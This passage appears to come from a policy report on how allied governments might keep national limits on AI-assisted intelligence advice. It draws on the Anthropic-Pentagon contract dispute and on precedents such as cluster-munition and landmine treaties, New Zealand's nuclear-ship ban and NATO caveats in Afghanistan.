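Allies have also watched the American government fight one of its suppliers over usage limits. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those bans in February. It had asked for "any lawful use" of Claude when renegotiating the contract, and Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

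Each side has a serious argument. Michael says that the Pentagon needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Armed forces answer to elected leaders, legislatures and courts, which gives them a democratic authority that a private company lacks. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to act lawfully would not preserve the company's limit on it. The company was also defending terms that the government had previously accepted, and a supplier is ordinarily free to decide what it will sell.

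In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the supply chain designation as retaliation. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an appeal in Washington was pending in September. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and the Maven work had moved months earlier, so the ruling had not kept the company's model in the system.

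CSET judges that the US government's actions worsened allies' existing worries about American suppliers. A government that sympathises with the Pentagon may conclude from the case that a foreign company should never be able to restrict its forces. Another may worry that Washington could push a tested model out of a product its staff rely on. Both would have a reason to want a model they control. NATO was better placed than some customers because its version already used other models.

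The dispute probably deepened European distrust rather than creating it. The Dutch parliament had called for more independence from Palantir in 2025, and doubts about American support for NATO have other causes. Few, if any, governments have publicly named the dispute as their main reason for rejecting an American platform.

The case is also less relevant to AI advice than it may seem. Anthropic's two bans did not stop American forces from using Claude in Maven to help with targeting, so an ally relying on those bans would still have had no rule requiring an analyst to check a warning of attack. A European supplier's terms might not last any longer. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act does not cover military use, so a European company that refused such a use would have only its contract to rely on. A government that wants human checks to continue after a change of supplier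 or of policy in Washington would have to require them of its own staff and make them a condition of buying the software.

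## What happened to earlier national limits inside alliances

Allies have little experience of national limits on AI advice, but decades of experience with other limits that the United States did not share. American allies have banned cluster munitions and landmines, refused nuclear weapons, and told their soldiers in Afghanistan to stay in one region. Most of these limits did not weaken under American influence, which suggests that alliances do not usually pull members towards the least restrictive partner. However, some allies dropped their limits for other reasons, and at least one limit was weaker than it looked.

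### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its parties from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. It had 112 parties by September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). They include 23 of NATO's 32 members, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). The United States has never joined.

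During negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments worried that its ban on assistance would stop them from fighting beside the Americans. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) explains that Article 21 addressed this worry. The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), allows parties to take part in operations with non-members that might use the weapon. A Dutch officer can therefore serve under an American commander who might order a cluster strike, but she may not use cluster munitions herself, or expressly request them when the choice of munition is hers alone. Her government still may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. It must also encourage its non-member partners to join the treaty and try to discourage them from using the weapon.

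Many acts fall between serving in that headquarters and firing the weapon. Suppose the Dutch officer asks for air support and an American pilot chooses to drop a cluster bomb. Article 21 does not clearly forbid her request, because she did not choose the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that the ban on assistance still applies in joint operations, so parties may not help plan a cluster strike, agree to rules of engagement that allow one, or store and transport a partner's stock. It believes that most parties agree and a small number do not. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also insists that the permission to cooperate be read together with the duty to discourage use.

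A few American allies have preferred a looser reading of Article 21. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2022), Australia, Canada, Lithuania and Britain objected in 2015 to a declaration condemning any use of cluster munitions by anyone, because they thought it conflicted with the article. The British government was still relying on the clause in June 2025, when a member of the House of Lords doubted that it would survive a legal challenge (Westminster Brief, *Cluster Munitions Convention*). This is a mild form of levelling down, because these states kept the ban on their own forces but avoided criticising a partner for something they had promised to discourage.

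German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. In July 2024 a television report quoted a US Army spokesperson confirming that American cluster shells had gone to Ukraine from a US base at Miesau in Germany. The defence minister and other German officials told the broadcaster they could not confirm that the shells had been there or crossed German territory. The law had not changed, and neither government had needed to argue about it.

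The central ban has held up much better. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty in 2008. Those parties include allies that fought alongside the United States in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.

Lithuania is the only state to have left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It had never used, produced or stockpiled the weapons, but its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024 and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government told the United Nations that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions". The convention's *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) called the decision unprecedented, and more than 47 states expressed concern or regret.

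Fear of Russia explains Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions much better than American pressure does. Article 21 already let Lithuania fight beside American forces, and Lithuania interpreted that clause broadly, so it needed to leave only if it wanted cluster munitions of its own. Germany, which is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, is a party to the convention, so the withdrawal left Lithuania with different treaty obligations from the ally whose troops would fight on its soil.

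The treaty's withdrawal rules may also have affected the timing. A member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that thinks it may need the weapon in an invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace.

### Landmines on the Russian border

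The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Like the Convention on Cluster Munitions, it does not let a state at war leave until the war ends. At the start of 2025, every NATO member except the United States belonged to it. It has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, so allies had to make their own arrangements for joint operations. Michael Schmitt notes in Articles of War that Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Montenegro, Poland and Britain issued declarations that let their forces give indirect support to partners who use mines.

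Many other parties took a stricter view. According to Human Rights Watch's *Promoting Prohibitions* (2010), they agreed that their forces may not plan the use of mines, transport them, or knowingly gain a military benefit from a partner's use of them. Under that last rule, a battalion could not deliberately shelter behind an American minefield.

The United States moved partway towards its allies' position on anti-personnel mines. In 2014 it adopted a policy of not using them outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump reversed this in his first term and President Biden restored it in 2022, which led Schmitt to describe the gap between American and allied practice as narrow "at least for the time being". A month after Schmitt wrote that, Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. It is hard to know how much allied opinion influenced the 2014 policy, but the case shows that a leading ally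 with looser rules can move towards its partners' limit and later move away from it.

Five allies then left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025).

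Governments do not always give their real reasons, so it helps to compare the states that left with those that stayed.

| NATO members in the Ottawa Convention at the start of 2025 | Number | Left by the end of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share a border with Russia | 6 | 5 |
| Share no border with Russia | 25 | 0 |

All 31 had the same permissive ally, the United States, which had stayed outside the Ottawa Convention since 1997. If American influence were the main cause, the exits should have started earlier and been more widespread. Instead, they followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and only states bordering Russia left. The comparison is imperfect because these states also depend heavily on American protection, but they wanted the freedom to lay their own mines. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs says in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that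 leaving allows Finland to start planning to bring back anti-personnel mines for its own defence.

Norway is the exception, because it borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Diplomats agreed the final text in Oslo, and Norwegian governments have campaigned for the treaty ever since. Norway's border with Russia is also shorter and more remote than Finland's. A government facing a serious threat therefore weighs that threat against what it would lose by giving up the limit.

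The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) gives more weight to the example one state sets for others. It argues that Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty had already affected the landmine treaty, and warns of a wider domino effect. The timing is consistent with this argument. Within a month of that departure, all five states had announced that they meant to leave the Ottawa Convention, and the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended doing so. A shared fear of Russia would also have produced exits at about the same time, so the timing cannot prove that one caused another. But leaving together surely made it easier. In the exclusion model, allies who keep a limit together run less risk than one who keeps it alone, and the same seems to be true of allies who drop a limit together.

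### Nuclear ships in New Zealand, nuclear storage in Scandinavia

New Zealand is the clearest case of the United States punishing an ally over a national limit. The two countries were allied with Australia under the ANZUS treaty of 1951. New Zealand's Labour Party, led by David Lange, won the 1984 election on a promise to make the country nuclear-free, and his government closed the ports to ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power.

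Young (1986) explains why New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships caused so much trouble. About a third of the US Navy's combat ships ran on nuclear power, and the navy refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. It could not keep that secret at a port that admitted only ships without nuclear weapons, because each visit would reveal that the ship carried none. In 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan. New Zealand refused because the ship might be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, according to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia.

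Within weeks, in February 1985, the United States cancelled ANZUS exercises and halted intelligence-sharing, according to a newspaper report from that December in the archive Papers Past. In the same report, an American defence official said the United States did not need New Zealand's four frigates or its ports for its own security, but wanted to "remind allies that a treaty is a treaty". Secretary of State George Shultz met Lange in June 1986 and failed to change his mind. "We part company as friends, but we part company," Shultz told reporters, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*.

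Sources differ on when the security guarantee formally ended. ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, dates it to 17 September 1986, while Te Ara's *Second cold war* puts it after New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987. The ban survived the loss of the guarantee and is still law.

Americans reasonably complained that New Zealand wanted the protection of a nuclear-armed navy whose ships it would not allow to visit. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* argued that the country had in effect left the alliance by its own choice. But polls found that three-quarters of New Zealanders wanted their country to be both nuclear-free and a full member of ANZUS, according to the International Churchill Society. For a 2010 study quoted in Pearls and Irritations, Amy Catalinac interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute and concluded that New Zealand's main motive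 was a wish for more independence in foreign policy.

The same Churchill Society article attributes Washington's firmness to a fear that other allies would copy New Zealand, since there were similar demands in Australia, Japan and some NATO countries. This complicates the exclusion model, because a leading power that expects others to follow has a reason to punish the first ally before others join it. New Zealand was also easy to punish because, by the Pentagon's own account, the United States needed little from it.

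Denmark and Norway also refused nuclear weapons, and both have remained full members of NATO. When the alliance decided in 1957 to store American warheads in Europe, with the agreement of the states concerned, both governments declined to have any on their territory in peacetime. American forces have visited both countries for exercises.

Several things made Norway and Denmark's refusal easier for Washington to accept. NATO had asked for volunteers, so they broke no promise by declining. They also left open what they would do in a war, which allowed NATO to plan for one. Their locations were also valuable. Norway is close to the bases of the Soviet (now Russian) Northern Fleet, and Denmark controls the exit from the Baltic Sea and has sovereignty over Greenland, where the United States had an important air base.

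Norway and Denmark did not ask whether visiting warships carried nuclear weapons. Norway announced in 1975 that it assumed they carried none, and Denmark had a similar practice. American captains could therefore continue refusing to confirm or deny that they had nuclear weapons aboard.

In April 1988 the Danish parliament voted that the government must remind each visiting warship of Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain objected strongly, and the prime minister, Poul Schlüter, called an election over Denmark's place in NATO. The next government settled for a more general reminder that did not require captains to reveal what their ships were carrying. Denmark's location and NATO membership were the same before and after the vote, so the pressure must have come from the attempt to apply the ban to individual ships.

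Denmark's refusal to host nuclear weapons was also less complete than Danes believed. In 1957 Prime Minister H. C. Hansen indicated in a private note to the American ambassador that he would not object to nuclear weapons in Greenland. The United States kept some there between 1958 and 1965. Danish voters learned about the note only in 1995.

New Zealand lost its security guarantee after keeping a limit that it could enforce, while Denmark kept its guarantee partly because it did not check closely whether its own limit was being followed. New Zealand still remained in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and in 2016 an American destroyer visited again under the 1987 law. By then the United States had long since removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, so admitting one no longer revealed anything secret about its weapons.

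### Caveats in Afghanistan

The closest precedent for the daily work of a headquarters is NATO's mission in Afghanistan, where allied troops served under one command with very different national restrictions, known as caveats. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, covers 2003 to 2009 and draws on about 85 interviews with officers and officials. NATO commanders knew of between 50 and 80 caveats. Nobody knew how many unwritten ones there were, and some units also held back from operations they expected to cause controversy at home.

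Caveats could endanger other allies. In 2006 a crowd attacked a Norwegian team in the northern Afghan town of Meymana. NATO could not send nearby troops, mostly Germans, because their governments did not let them leave their own areas. British soldiers eventually came, and an American general called it "a near thing", according to Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* (2014). In 2008 a French training team reached an important operation about 24 hours late because it needed permission from Paris. General John Craddock, then NATO's top commander, said that caveats "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan".

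The burden was uneven. By the end of 2009 Canada had lost 138 soldiers and had a contingent of 2,830, while Germany had lost 29 and had 4,245. Canada's losses were about seven times Germany's relative to the size of their contingents. Caveats were only part of the reason, because the Canadians were in Kandahar, one of the most violent provinces. But Germany's caveats helped keep its troops out of such places.

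Saideman and Auerswald's main finding is that caveats came from domestic politics. Of the eight larger contingents from countries with coalition governments for at least part of the period, seven had significant restrictions. The parties that liked the mission least demanded conditions for agreeing to it, and every party then had to agree before a condition could be removed. Where one leader could decide, the restrictions depended on that person's experience and priorities. They also tested whether the threat of terrorism, public opinion or national military culture explained the restrictions, and found that none matched the pattern. Their result about threat does not contradict the landmine case, since terrorism from Afghanistan worried Europeans much less than an invasion would.

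American, British and Canadian officials spent years trying to persuade allies to lift their caveats, and several NATO summits addressed them. If pressure from leading allies works, it should have worked in this case. Saideman and Auerswald classify 16 contingents by how restricted they were. Of the 12 that started with medium or tight restrictions, only the Canadian and French contingents clearly moved to loose ones.

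The alliance played a part in both changes. In 2004 a Canadian general, Rick Hillier, commanded the whole NATO force but had to telephone Ottawa to overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian troops. He began calling the troops "CAN'T BATs", a pun on the military abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. A year later he became head of Canada's armed forces and gave commanders in the field much more freedom. In France, President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO after his election in 2007 and concluded that he had to contribute more to get it. He moved French troops from Kabul to a more dangerous area nearby.

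This gives some support to a weaker form of the levelling-down view than its supporters might expect. Public criticism achieved little. An officer's frustration in an allied post and a president's ambition achieved more, but only in countries where one person could act on them. Less restricted contingents did seem to gain the influence that Sarkozy hoped for. The change was not permanent, because in 2010 Canada was planning to move its soldiers to a training mission away from combat, which would require new restrictions.

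In 2009, when fighting spread into Germany's area, the German defence minister lifted a restriction on some offensive operations. Members of the parliamentary defence committee did not find out until July, and were surprised. Saideman and Auerswald think German practice probably tightened again after a disastrous airstrike near Kunduz that September. As with landmines, the rule changed because of danger, but this time there was no vote or public explanation.

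Another caveat failed because no one monitored compliance. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel, had to collect heavy weapons in the Panjshir Valley in the winter of 2003–04, but Belgium allowed its troops to work only at Kabul airport and the NATO headquarters. The defence minister refused to make an exception. Housen took his soldiers to the valley anyway, largely because the government could not check and would hear of it only if someone died.

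NATO mostly came to accept the remaining caveats. The Canadian historian Sean Maloney told a parliamentary committee that they had been "a huge problem" in Kabul in 2004 but less of one in the south (openparliament.ca). One reason may be that the allies willing to fight in the south had fewer caveats to begin with. *NATO at War* argues that the alliance needs such exceptions, because members that could not opt out of dangerous tasks would vote against most missions.

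### From bombs and ships to advice

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI advice. A government can keep out a bomb or a ship because it is in one place at a time, but AI advice can arrive unnoticed inside a partner's report.

Visibility was less reliable in the older cases than this contrast suggests. German officials could not confirm whether cluster shells were on an American base in their own country, and most Danes knew nothing of the weapons in Greenland for decades. Those facts still came out, because shells travel on lorries and agreements leave papers in archives. Text written by a language model leaves no such trace unless someone keeps a log. Housen risked discovery if one of his soldiers died, but an analyst who breaks a rule by pasting an intercept into a chatbot is much less likely to be caught. An AI limit without its own way to check compliance would therefore probably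 work less well than the Belgian caveat.

Governments could nevertheless borrow from each of these arrangements.

| Earlier arrangement | Possible version for AI advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21: work with non-members, but do not use or request the weapon | Analysts may read a partner's AI-written assessments but may not write or request them | Such assessments arrive without a request |
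| Nordic practice: announce the rule, ask no questions about ships | Tell partners the rule, but do not ask which model they used | The ally cannot know whether a report complies |
| New Zealand: admit no ship without assurance that it complies | Accept no assessment without a label saying how AI was used | The partner may refuse and share less |
| Afghan caveat: troops stay out of certain tasks | Forces do not act on an AI-written warning until a person has checked it | Breaches are hard to notice |

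The second and third rows describe a dilemma. A partner that treats its models as secret is in the position of the US Navy in 1985, and an ally that insists on a label is asking it to confirm or deny that a model was used. The Danish experience suggests that Washington would tolerate a general rule much more readily than a question about each report. But a mistaken assessment may affect what a minister believes, which a nuclear weapon aboard a ship in harbour does not, so not asking would undermine the limit's purpose more than it did for Denmark. Labels would reveal less of what the partner wants to keep secret if they stated only that AI had helped, without naming the model.

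The limits that survived pressure were also unusual in how many people cared about them. Campaigners, survivors and sympathetic governments have defended the bans on landmines and cluster munitions for decades, and most New Zealanders supported their country's ports policy. A rule that intelligence analysts must read the original intercepts seems very unlikely to become an election issue. The daily temptation to abandon it would also be stronger. A country at peace gives up little from day to day by not owning cluster munitions, but analysts bound by such a rule would regularly see colleagues without it finish their reports sooner.

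Leaving a treaty is a public act, so the exits of 2025 and 2026 are easy to count. Most limits on AI advice are policies that a ministry can rewrite, or let its staff ignore, without telling other states. The German change of 2009 is therefore a better guide to how such a limit might end than Lithuania's letter to the United Nations, and a lack of announced withdrawals would be poor evidence that AI limits were holding.

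The caveats in Afghanistan are a more useful basis for prediction because, like AI limits, they were national rules about how staff and soldiers work. Caveats that several parties had negotiated tended to last, while those that depended on one general or president could disappear when that person was replaced. Allies should therefore find it fairly hard to change a limit on AI advice that a coalition government wrote into law. A limit that exists only as a defence ministry directive, as Britain's does, could change as quickly as Canada's caveats did under Hillier.
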